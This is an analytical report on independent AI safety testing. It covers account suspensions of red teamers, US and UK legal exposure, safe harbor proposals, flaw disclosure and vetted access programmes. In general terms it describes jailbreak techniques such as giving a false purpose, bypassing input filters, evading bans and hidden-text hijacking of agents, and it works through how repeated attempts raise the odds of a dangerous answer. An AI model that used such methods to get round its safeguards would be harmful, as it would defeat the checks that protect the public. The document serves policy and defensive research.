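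Professional credentials don't prove good faith either. Anthropic describes an attacker who broke into companies, extorted them, and claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of his victims. If that's true, anyone who checked his bounty history could have taken him for a good-faith researcher. In a related case, attackers used a stolen AI API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the account behind that key would have stopped them, but it would also have cut off the key's owner.

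The biology cases are more difficult. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five, all involving researchers whose work could aid the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. These researchers were using Claude for help with biology, not testing it, so their bans are weak evidence of how Anthropic treats red teamers. The bans do illustrate what a company may count as evidence when a request is ambiguous.

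McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, quotes Anthropic as saying that users had circumvented regional access controls and tried to obscure the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Scientists sometimes do such experiments to prepare for natural outbreaks.

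Getting around a regional block clearly breaks the rules, but it is weak evidence that someone is working on weapons, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve would have to do it to ask about any subject, including crop yields. Hiding the purpose of the work is stronger evidence, because an honest virologist usually benefits from explaining what she is doing.

But red teamers also hide their purpose. A common way to attack a safeguard is to give the model a false reason for the request, such as that a phishing email is for staff training. A reviewer who reads the transcript will see someone lying to get forbidden material. A tester might differ from a malicious user in that she deceives only the model and is open with the company, ideally before she starts. Southen published his findings, which counts in his favour, but Midjourney could have learned of them only after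 he had sent the prompts.

Kapoor, one of the safe harbor paper's lead authors, accepts that companies may have good reasons to ban some uses, but he told VentureBeat that he objected to a single set of terms for malicious users and safety researchers. In biology, though, a company can reasonably act on weaker evidence than elsewhere, because a missed weapons project could kill a great many people, while a mistaken ban may delay a scientist's work by weeks. That argument doesn't apply to someone who checks whether an image generator copies copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney would need a better reason to ban him without explanation.

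### Losing a model without losing an account

In June 2026 researchers lost access to two of the most capable models, though no company had suspended their accounts. Days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took both offline to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. Fable had been unavailable for two weeks by 26 June, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Americans lost access too, perhaps because an ordinary account doesn't show a user's nationality.

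Officials had grown worried after Anthropic warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws, which hackers could exploit. Many cybersecurity experts thought the government had overreacted. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable done by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. He said he had found no risks that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose. Amazon's research isn't neutral, because the company has a stake in Anthropic's success, but the government would still have to show what risk Fable added beyond that of models hackers could already use.

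In September Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and partly credited their safeguards. This supports Stamos less than it seems to, because nobody could misuse the models while they were offline, and skilled attackers may have gone undetected.

The withdrawal was in some ways worse than a ban for a tester halfway through an evaluation of Fable 5. A colleague with another account couldn't finish the run for her, and there was no decision against her to appeal. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat her tests to check her existing results. But she kept her account and could continue her projects on older Claude models. By the autumn Anthropic was offering Fable models again.

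Some researchers never had access. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at Trump's request, it would at first release its new Sol model only to customers approved by his administration. Earlier that month Trump had signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before their public release, if their developers agree. If such reviews become routine, even independent researchers who carefully follow a developer's rules will more often have to wait while approved customers are already using its new model.

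### What the cases can't show

These cases don't show how many researchers have lost access. They also can't show how often companies wrongly suspend good-faith testers, because that would require knowing how many such testers there are and how many were not suspended.

Public complaints come only from people who chose to speak out, so they don't reveal how many testers have been suspended. Twenty complainants could be half of 40 suspended testers or 1% of 2,000. Researchers may keep quiet because they hope to get their accounts back or don't want to publicise which rules they broke. Some complainants may be misusers who call themselves researchers. The cases cluster in 2024 and 2026 partly because that is when somebody collected or posted them, so their dates are not reliable evidence of a trend.

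Companies select their cases too. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel misuse it found, not typical misuse. Neither a Russian espionage group nor Southen's ban is a sound basis for judging the average ban.

Transparency reports don't yet show how many researchers have lost access. If Anthropic had wrongly banned 1,000 testers in the first half of 2026, they would make up fewer than one in 10,000 of the bans it reported, too few to noticeably change the total.

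A company could publish more useful figures without deciding who counts as a researcher. It could report how many people said in their appeals that they had been doing research, and how many of those appeals succeeded. The first number would include some false claims and leave out researchers who never appealed.

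## What legal risks do testers face, and what research is deterred?

A developer that closes a tester's account could also sue her, and a prosecutor could charge her with a crime for a few kinds of test. Under US law, asking a chatbot for a phishing email breaks a contract but probably isn't hacking. It can be a serious crime to ask an image generator for sexual images of children, even if the tester only wants to get the generator fixed.

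### Breach of contract

Breach of contract is the easiest legal risk to incur. A tester accepts the developer's terms when she opens an account, so jailbreaking the model breaks the agreement whatever her motives. Longpre and colleagues note that the company can then take legal action as well as close the account.

To win substantial damages, though, a company normally has to show how much the breach cost it, and a few hundred forbidden prompts cost a large AI company almost nothing. Collecting data in bulk is riskier. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a court found in 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment. But hiQ was a business that sold what it made from the data.

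In a case closer to research, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts for its reports on hate speech. X said the reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed. Even if a doctoral student won such a case, they might not be able to afford the legal fees.

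### Computer hacking law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the authorisation they have. Prosecutors can enforce it, and companies can sue under it if they can show losses, usually of at least $5,000 within a year.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. This broke his department's rules, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database. A person violates this part of the law by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders, not by using areas open to them for a bad reason.

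On that reading, a tester who logs in to her own account and asks for a phishing email isn't hacking, because she is allowed to use the model, even though its developer forbids that purpose. A federal court in Washington had reached a similar result in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Academics in that case wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test them for discrimination, and the judge concluded that breaking the sites' terms would not violate the CFAA. However, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password. Longpre and colleagues also warn that the law is complicated for attacks that make a model behave in unintended ways.

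Testers face more risk if they trick an AI agent into opening another customer's files, use someone else's API key, or come back after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop, although breaking Facebook's terms alone would not have been enough. A banned researcher who opens a new account under another email address is in a similar position, particularly if the developer has told her in writing to stay away.

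British law is stricter. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent for access "of the kind in question", and anyone who gains access knowing this commits an offence. A developer could argue that it never consented to jailbreaking. The Act as passed has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for security researchers.

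Longpre and colleagues say the legal risks "are not theoretical", but they support this mainly with older cases from computer security. Their closest AI example is the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The newspaper had prompted ChatGPT until it reproduced *Times* articles, and OpenAI alleged in its motion to dismiss claims that this was hacking. OpenAI was defending itself, not suing a tester, but the episode shows that a developer's lawyers may describe persistent prompting as hacking when the results embarrass their client.

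Longpre and colleagues mention no case of a developer suing an independent AI tester by March 2024. They would have had good reason to mention one, so the omission suggests that such suits were rare or unknown at that point. It isn't evidence about the years since, or about threatening letters, which recipients may prefer not to publicise.

### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to promote security or safety.

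A researcher might find that a chatbot rates otherwise identical job applications lower when the applicant has a typically Black name, or that a model gives a teenager dangerous dieting advice. These flaws are serious, but nobody can use them to break into anything, so they probably aren't security flaws. HackerOne (2025), a company that runs bug bounties, told the White House's science office that the policy does not explicitly cover tests for toxic content and other harms outside security. HackerOne would benefit commercially from more outside testing, but its reading fits the policy's wording.

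The Justice Department knew of the problem by 15 April 2024, when its computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research into whether AI systems are trustworthy and safe. The next day, according to its *Public Policy* page, HackerOne asked the department for a charging policy that would protect this research. In 2025 HackerOne was still complaining that this protection was missing.

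The gap may matter less than it seems, because the policy only helps people who might otherwise have broken the law. After *Van Buren*, someone who tests a chatbot for bias through her own account probably doesn't need the policy. Tests that reach other people's data or get past a login are the most likely to violate the CFAA, and these look much more like the security research that the policy covers. A bias researcher who returns after a ban has the most to worry about, since she may have lost her authorisation and isn't looking for a security flaw.

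The policy guides federal prosecutors, who could change it, but it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

### The copyright exemption that failed

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids circumventing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Companies can sue over violations, and wilful violations for commercial gain can be crimes. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have an exemption, and AI researchers asked for their own in the round that ended in 2024.

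The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes Jonathan Weiss's petition to let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy supported him and asked for a broader exemption, including for research on sexual imagery, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. A group of academics joined them, and Longpre testified at the hearing. Senator Mark Warner wrote in support of the research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, also favoured one for AI.

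Three groups opposed the exemption request: a trade association for app makers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of creative industries. No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name. The disc-licensing bodies feared that an exemption for anything containing AI would cover disc players and televisions. All three groups thought the request was premature, and the licensing bodies and the creative coalition argued that the researchers' real obstacle was the contracts they had signed.

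The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with that last argument and recommended against the exemption. She accepted that the research was important and that its use of any copyrighted material was probably lawful. But the researchers had to show that section 1201 was what hindered their work, and she found that they hadn't.

On the evidence before her, Perlmutter concluded that opening new accounts, getting around request limits and evading safeguards did not appear to be circumvention under section 1201, partly because of what the section protects. To violate it, a tester must bypass a measure, such as a password or encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. The academics described adding text to a prompt to get it past an input filter, but it isn't clear that this gives the tester access to any copyrighted work. Nobody had settled whether the models were copyrightable,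 and users of a hosted service may never reach the model itself, because other programs can sit between them and it.

She also explained why an exemption would be of little practical use. Suppose the Librarian had granted it and a developer then banned the researcher with the phishing email. The developer could not sue the researcher under section 1201 for getting past the filter, but the researcher would still have broken her contract. The company would not have to reopen her account, sell her more usage or keep an old model online until she had finished. The supporters' own draft would have covered only work done with the permission of the system's owner or operator, and a researcher who has permission doesn't need an exemption.

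Perlmutter twice quoted the safe harbor paper against its supporters. She cited its statement that legal protection alone does not prevent suspensions, and she took its point about Llama's popularity with testers as a sign that section 1201 wasn't hindering work on downloadable models.

The Librarian followed her advice in the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 28 October. Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

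The researchers lost, but they still gained something from the ruling, because testers have less to fear from section 1201 if it doesn't cover common testing methods. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, writes that the ruling lessened researchers' legal risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns, however, that breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. The Register also had limited evidence for its view of section 1201, and a judge could disagree with it in an actual case.

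Perlmutter invited the researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 was harming their work, and a new round is now under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due in August 2026, and the Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that the Office intends to renew the exemption for security research. The topics of the new classes he names include captioning, smart televisions, video games and repair. None covers AI testing, but he doesn't name all ten.

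### Content that is illegal to generate

Criminal law on generated content is the hardest of these limits to get around, because the developer's consent doesn't remove it. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model for certain content, especially images or video, can be illegal in some jurisdictions, even for red teaming.

Testing for sexual images of children carries the clearest legal risk. US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and a separate provision covers obscene images even if no real child exists. A tester who checks whether an image generator will produce such images commits an offence if it does. Someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them may have a defence, but a systematic test can't rely on it because it might need hundreds of attempts. Running the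 model on the tester's own computer increases the risk because the images are then on the tester's disk.

Prosecutors have charged people who used image generators in this way, though the defendant in the best-known case was not a tester. In 2024 they charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, alleging that he had made thousands of such images with Stable Diffusion, a downloadable model. A judge dismissed on constitutional grounds the count for possessing obscene images in his own home, but let the charges for producing and distributing them stand. The prosecutors appealed the dismissal. It gives researchers little protection, because it concerned private possession at home and a researcher would be producing the images, perhaps at a university.

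In November 2025 the UK government announced plans to let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can generate child abuse images. Independent researchers without authorisation would still be unable to do this work legally. Limiting testing to a short list of approved organisations is probably right given how much harm the material does, but it would be much harder to justify for tests of phishing or bias.

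### What do researchers avoid?

Longpre and colleagues also report, from informal discussions, that some researchers are deterred from testing until somebody else has done a similar test. They then copy its limits, so important work starts late or becomes narrower. Some choose milder subjects, such as harmless prompt attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of more disturbing images.

Out of fear, researchers who don't know what they may publish sometimes share their findings only with close contacts. Other people then can't reproduce the work, and users may learn of flaws later. The paper also reports that researchers had a strong impression of favouritism at OpenAI, where knowing someone seemed to make it easier to get into the company's access programmes, while outsiders might receive no reply. Overworked staff and a backlog of applications may explain part of this, according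 to the paper.

The authors warn that their sample leaves out people who decided against such work, which could make deterrence look smaller than it is. But colleagues with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, which would make it look larger. The paper doesn't state how many people reported each problem, so readers can't tell whether many people or only a few mentioned avoiding dangerous topics.

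The same behaviour can have other causes. A researcher might prefer text to images because text is cheaper to grade, or because of the criminal laws just described. She might choose Llama because she can inspect its internal workings, and Longpre and colleagues also say that rigorous testing requires this. Keeping a new jailbreak private for a few weeks can be good practice if it gives the developer time to fix the flaw.

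Many researchers have clearly not been deterred. The Copyright Office's record cites several published studies of jailbreaking, including one that took its 13 forbidden scenarios, among them fraud, hate speech and malware, from OpenAI's own usage policy. The researchers systematically broke those rules and published the results under their own names. Such studies show that the rules did not stop red teaming of closed models altogether, but they can't show how many more studies there would have been without the rules.

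Fear of suspension can change what researchers study even if companies rarely suspend anyone. Suppose testing an image generator for sexualised pictures of real people would be worth ten points to a researcher's career, and testing a chatbot for bad arithmetic would be worth nine. Losing her account would set her back 100 points, because she needs it for all her other work. She should switch to arithmetic if she thinks the riskier test has more than a 1% chance of getting her banned. She loses one point by switching, but the public may lose far more, since people already know that chatbots can get sums wrong.

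With a true ban risk of 2%, about four of 200 researchers facing this choice would lose their accounts if they all went ahead, and none would if they all switched. An absence of bans could therefore mean that companies tolerate testing or that everyone is too frightened to try it, so the small number of public suspensions is weak evidence against deterrence.

But this argument shows only that deterrence is possible, and people's stated fears don't show how much of it occurs. In a 2016 survey by a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, for example, 60% of computer security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure, so most of those who worried about legal action must have cooperated at least some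 of the time.

AI researchers may behave differently from people who test purchased software, because a chatbot's developer can cut off their access and a seller of software usually can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still recommends safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, so the concern has outlasted the early debates. The recommendation doesn't show how much research people have avoided out of fear.

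A good survey would ask a random sample of AI researchers, including those who have never tested a closed model, which projects they had dropped and why. Changes in company policy could provide better evidence, because they don't depend on researchers' accounts of their own motives. OpenAI extended its protection to academic safety research in early 2024, after reading a draft of the safe harbor paper. If fear was holding back much work, studies of OpenAI's riskier behaviours should have increased afterwards compared with studies of similar models whose developers offered no such protection.

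## How would a safe harbor protect good-faith testers?

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers, which they called a legal safe harbor, and not to close their accounts, which they called a technical safe harbor. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter released with the paper that made much the same request, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both promises would be voluntary, like the pledge leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year after that pledge, the Federation wrote that few of the companies had kept it.

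### The two promises

Longpre and colleagues drafted wording for companies to adopt. In the legal part, the company promises not to threaten or sue a researcher who follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, the rules on how outsiders may test its systems and report what they find. It also agrees to treat her work as authorised under hacking law, to make no claim under section 1201, and to waive any terms that forbid the tests. If somebody else sues her, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith. The open letter, quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), used the word "indemnify", which usually means covering someone's losses, but the drafted wording doesn't promise that. A company also can't waive criminal law, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to write separate protections for tests that might produce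 illegal content.

In the technical part, the company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of researchers who follow the same rules. It must not restrict a study because the results could hurt its business. It must also offer an independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeal, and reinstate people it has wrongly penalised.

For her part, the researcher must report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, avoid disrupting the service, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. In return, she may test for any output that the usage policy forbids, which is far more than most companies' security programmes allow.

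Longpre and colleagues care most about who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith under the legal promise. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgement for themselves. Under such a policy, a researcher whose findings embarrass a company would depend on that company's opinion of her motives.

### A suspended study of medical advice

Suppose a university team wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The team plans to send 4,000 questions over eight weeks, some written as if by patients asking how much paracetamol they can take or whether they can stop their insulin. After four weeks a classifier flags the paracetamol questions, and the developer suspends the team's account.

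If the developer has made only the legal promise, the team needn't fear a lawsuit, but its study is half finished and it still has no account. If the developer has made only the technical promise, the team gets its account back and finishes the study, but the university's lawyers may delay publication because the developer could still sue for breach of contract.

With both promises in place, the team could be protected in either of two ways. In the first, a trusted third party approves the study before it starts. Longpre and colleagues suggest universities, nonprofits and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government pilot that shares computing power and data with researchers. The University of Michigan has acted as this kind of intermediary for outside research on Meta's user data. A university reviewing the medical team's plan would judge it by the university's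 own standards and issue an API key that the developer can trace back to the university. When the overdose questions set off the classifier, the developer would see where the key came from and could ask the university about the study.

Longpre and colleagues set no deadline for this approval. Developers would keep some control over access, so they could still suspend accounts. The university would be responsible for any misuse of its keys, which would give it a reason to check applications properly and perhaps to turn down the riskier ones.

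The second route is an appeal, and an appendix to the paper sketches how it might work. The team registers its study in advance, listing its members, API key, affiliation, timetable and the forbidden topics it will cover. When the classifier flags the account, the developer checks the registration to see whether the team belongs to a recognised institution, whether the flagged prompts fit the plan, and whether anyone has broken the disclosure rules. The medical team should pass this check. If the developer still has concerns, it can suspend the account and give its reasons to the team's supervisor. The team can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and the developer can ask the head of department to vouch for the work. The paper suggests 30 days for the appeal.

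Thirty days is too slow for this study. The team would get its account back around the end of the eight weeks it had planned for, and by then the developer might have updated the model. If it had, half the answers would come from each version, and the team might have to start again. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that researchers often need continuous access to an unchanging model, but neither promise includes it.

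The appendix is also narrower than the paper's main text, which offers an appeal to anyone whose public interest research leads to a suspension. The appendix describes an appeal only for people who registered beforehand, and its first test is affiliation with a recognised institution. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned three times, might well have failed that test.

### Objections

Longpre and colleagues argue that misusers could not gain protection just by calling themselves researchers, because both protections depend on what a person does, judged afterwards. Someone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses the protection. They borrow part of this argument from Abdo and others, who proposed a safe harbor for research on social media platforms in 2022 and argued that it would not enable more malicious use.

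That argument is convincing for the legal promise. A fraudster who wants phishing emails isn't worried that an AI company will sue him for breach of contract, so a promise not to sue doesn't help him. The argument is less convincing for the technical promise, because he does want his account to stay open.

A developer also can't be sure of a tester's intentions. Registration partly solves this because the developer only has to compare the tester's prompts with the registered plan. If the medical team starts asking for malware, the developer can see the mismatch without knowing the reason for it. A patient misuser with a real university post could still register a plausible plan and stick to it. According to the paper, requiring an institution's approval would rule out the vast majority of malicious actors. This seems reasonable, though the paper offers no data.

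Developers can exempt researchers and still monitor their accounts. In the appendix, the classifier still flags a registered account and the developer still reviews the flag. But reviewing flags takes staff time, and protected keys would be worth stealing because a thief could pass off his prompts as research. Limiting the number of requests and making a quick call to the university would reduce that risk.

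The third parties might not be independent either. Longpre and colleagues concede that their first route would have "severe limitations" if companies picked only a few partners or left out their critics, and they propose that NAIRR help choose the partners. But AI developers donate credits for their models to NAIRR, so it also has reasons to keep them happy. If an appeals process published its criteria and outcomes, companies would find it harder to influence unnoticed, because outsiders could see which studies repeatedly lost their appeals.

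The paper argues that the benefits of a safe harbor outweigh the risk of misuse, but it doesn't measure either. It calls for fuller engagement with counterarguments and for empirical study of the trade-offs.

### When one answer is enough to do harm

Judging conduct afterwards works best when the harm is small or builds up slowly. If someone posing as a researcher collects phishing emails from a model for a month, the developer can close the account and warn the targets. But the developer can't take back a working recipe for a biological weapon once that person has it.

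A safe harbor lets a tester keep trying for longer, but the developer can keep its filters, so she gets a dangerous answer only if they fail. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, and a developer normally bans an account after 50 suspicious attempts. A misuser with one account then has about a 2.5% chance of getting the answer. If he passes as a researcher and makes 2,000 attempts, his chance rises to about 63%. An investigation may later expose him, but he will have the answer by then, and the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder.

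The paper's reply therefore fails here for the technical promise, though the legal promise remains fairly harmless. The solution is to approve testers beforehand, the first of the two routes that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Developers already do this for biology. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. People apply through HackerOne, and accepted applicants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest protected model and a set of harmful biology questions to try to make it answer. OpenAI also selects applicants for its biology bounty.

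Anthropic and OpenAI both make participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may reveal that they took part, but they need its consent to describe any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. The agreement for the 2025 version of OpenAI's biology programme covered all prompts, answers and findings (OpenAI, 2025). It makes sense to keep a working jailbreak secret. A fixed one may also need care, because it might still work on another company's model. In that case the other company ought to know, but the tester can't warn it without permission.

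An independent body could do the vetting instead, and let researchers publish how often the safeguards failed without publishing the method. That would keep most of the protection against a single catastrophic answer, and readers wouldn't have to depend on the developer for the result.

### The 2025 proposal for reporting flaws

A year after the safe harbor paper, 34 authors published *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on what happens after a tester finds a flaw. Longpre and Appel write in their summary that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one of several affected companies.

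They propose a standard flaw report that would list the system, the time of the test, the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the policy that the output breaks. For a flaw in a model's answers, the report should also include how often the flaw occurs. The medical team might report that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in 37 of 1,000 attempts, or 3.7%, with a margin of error of a little over one percentage point. A rate like this is much more useful to a developer than a screenshot of one terrible answer, which could be a fluke.

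Developers would open disclosure programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and might pay for reports. Longpre and Appel want more than an email address: a system that lets people report anonymously and keep talking to the company while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. Anonymity would give an account holder only limited protection, since a developer could search its logs for the prompts in the report.

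The safe harbor in Longpre and Appel's summary puts the burden of proof on the company, which should not take legal action without evidence that the researcher broke its rules. They don't mention suspensions there, so this promise alone would leave the medical team without an account.

Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone it affects, such as the model's developer, the companies that build apps on it, and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, which the Center would set for sensitive flaws. If the dangerous dose came from a source that several models had learned from, one report could lead to several repairs. Criminals would want to steal the Center's collection of unfixed flaws, and Longpre and Appel don't name an organisation to run the Center or pay for it.

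They recommend reporting platforms such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence, and people from all three helped write the paper. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Cohen and Sherrets, openly presents HackerOne as a co-author. These organisations know how disclosure works in practice, and they also stand to gain customers.

### What companies promise

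In March 2024, none of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues compared had a full legal safe harbor for research beyond security.

| Company, March 2024 | Safe harbor | Explained its blocks to users | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and, from late January 2024, some academic safety research | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its own discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only, at its own discretion | No | No |
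| Cohere | None, but allowed stress tests if users reported forbidden outputs at once | No | No |
| Google | None | In part | No |
| Inflection | None | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

Some of this is out of date. Anthropic and Google, for example, now accept appeals. But in February 2025, Stanford HAI found that no major developer yet had comprehensive protections for outside evaluation.

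Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 contains a legal safe harbor for people who look for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who, "in our sole determination", have made a good-faith effort. It therefore keeps the discretion that Longpre and colleagues objected to, although it generally presumes good faith in people who follow its guidelines. The policy doesn't cover jailbreaks or harmful answers. Anthropic invites people to email it about those, but its usage policy forbids jailbreaking without authorisation, so a researcher who sends a detailed report may be giving Anthropic evidence that she broke its rules.

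OpenAI's 2024 bounty terms went further in one respect by extending legal protection to research on "model issues". However, OpenAI paid nothing for jailbreaks and took those reports through a separate form. It explained that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that does pay for some of them. It covers, among other things, hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time, as well as ways to evade account bans. It still excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns. OpenAI considers flaws that lead directly to user harm case by case, but only if they have a discrete fix. The medical team's finding might qualify under that clause, but a 3.7% rate of bad advice probably has no such fix.

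A bounty pays testers but doesn't necessarily protect them from lawsuits or suspensions, and OpenAI mentions neither in its announcement of the new programme. The company's usage policies also ban "unsolicited safety testing". A public bounty presumably solicits the tests it covers, but nobody solicited the medical team's study.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, introduced in January (HackerOne, 2026), is a broader promise that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith AI researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections, and exempts their work from conflicting terms and usage policies. The statement covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so tests for bad medical advice count as well as tests for security holes. In separate guidance, HackerOne tells companies that they shouldn't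 decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and that they can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

The statement doesn't mention suspensions or appeals. The exemption should make it harder to justify a ban for breaking the usage policy, but a company whose contract lets it close accounts for any reason wouldn't need that justification. The promise also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a hospital adopts the statement for a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model, the hospital won't sue the medical team, but OpenAI can still close the account.

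Customers have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, while its older safe harbor for security research is on by default for new programmes. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any AI developer that has adopted the AI safe harbor.

### The EU's rules on outside evaluators

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its most detailed protection for testers is in a voluntary code. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues noted that the Act would make developers of the most powerful models document their "internal and/or external adversarial testing", which doesn't guarantee outsiders a role. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't have to show this another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists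 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Midjourney are not on the list.

That chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models that pose "systemic risk". Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 developers would have such models. Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test a model before release. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, found nobody qualified.

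After releasing a model, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. The same exception for similarly safe models applies. An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the company for money, operations or management, and the company doesn't control its conclusions. Signatories also agree to take no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results.

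The evaluators must meet five conditions. They must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, which is much shorter than the 90 days common in security research. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk.

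The Code doesn't define technical retaliation, but closing an account because of a test is the obvious example. If that counts, signatories have promised both kinds of safe harbor, though only to a small group. The promise seems to cover evaluators the company has chosen from applicants under its own published criteria, so an uninvited team with an ordinary account probably isn't protected.

The medical team might not be chosen if it applied. The Code requires signatories to assess four systemic risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, but a company could reasonably conclude that bad advice about paracetamol is not one. If a company retaliated against an evaluator it had chosen, this part of the Code provides no appeal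 procedure and no independent body to decide whether she had met the five conditions.

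## Do vetted access programmes solve the problem?

Developers have been more willing to approve particular users than to protect everyone who tests in good faith. In a vetted access programme, a developer checks who someone is and what they do, then gives them more permissive or deeper access to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both run detailed programmes for cybersecurity, but these help people who use a model to find flaws in other software and do little for those testing the model itself.

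### How OpenAI approves security workers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it as Daybreak. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone patching a program or someone planning to attack it. Rules meant to stop attackers had often hindered honest users, so OpenAI would also consider who was asking.

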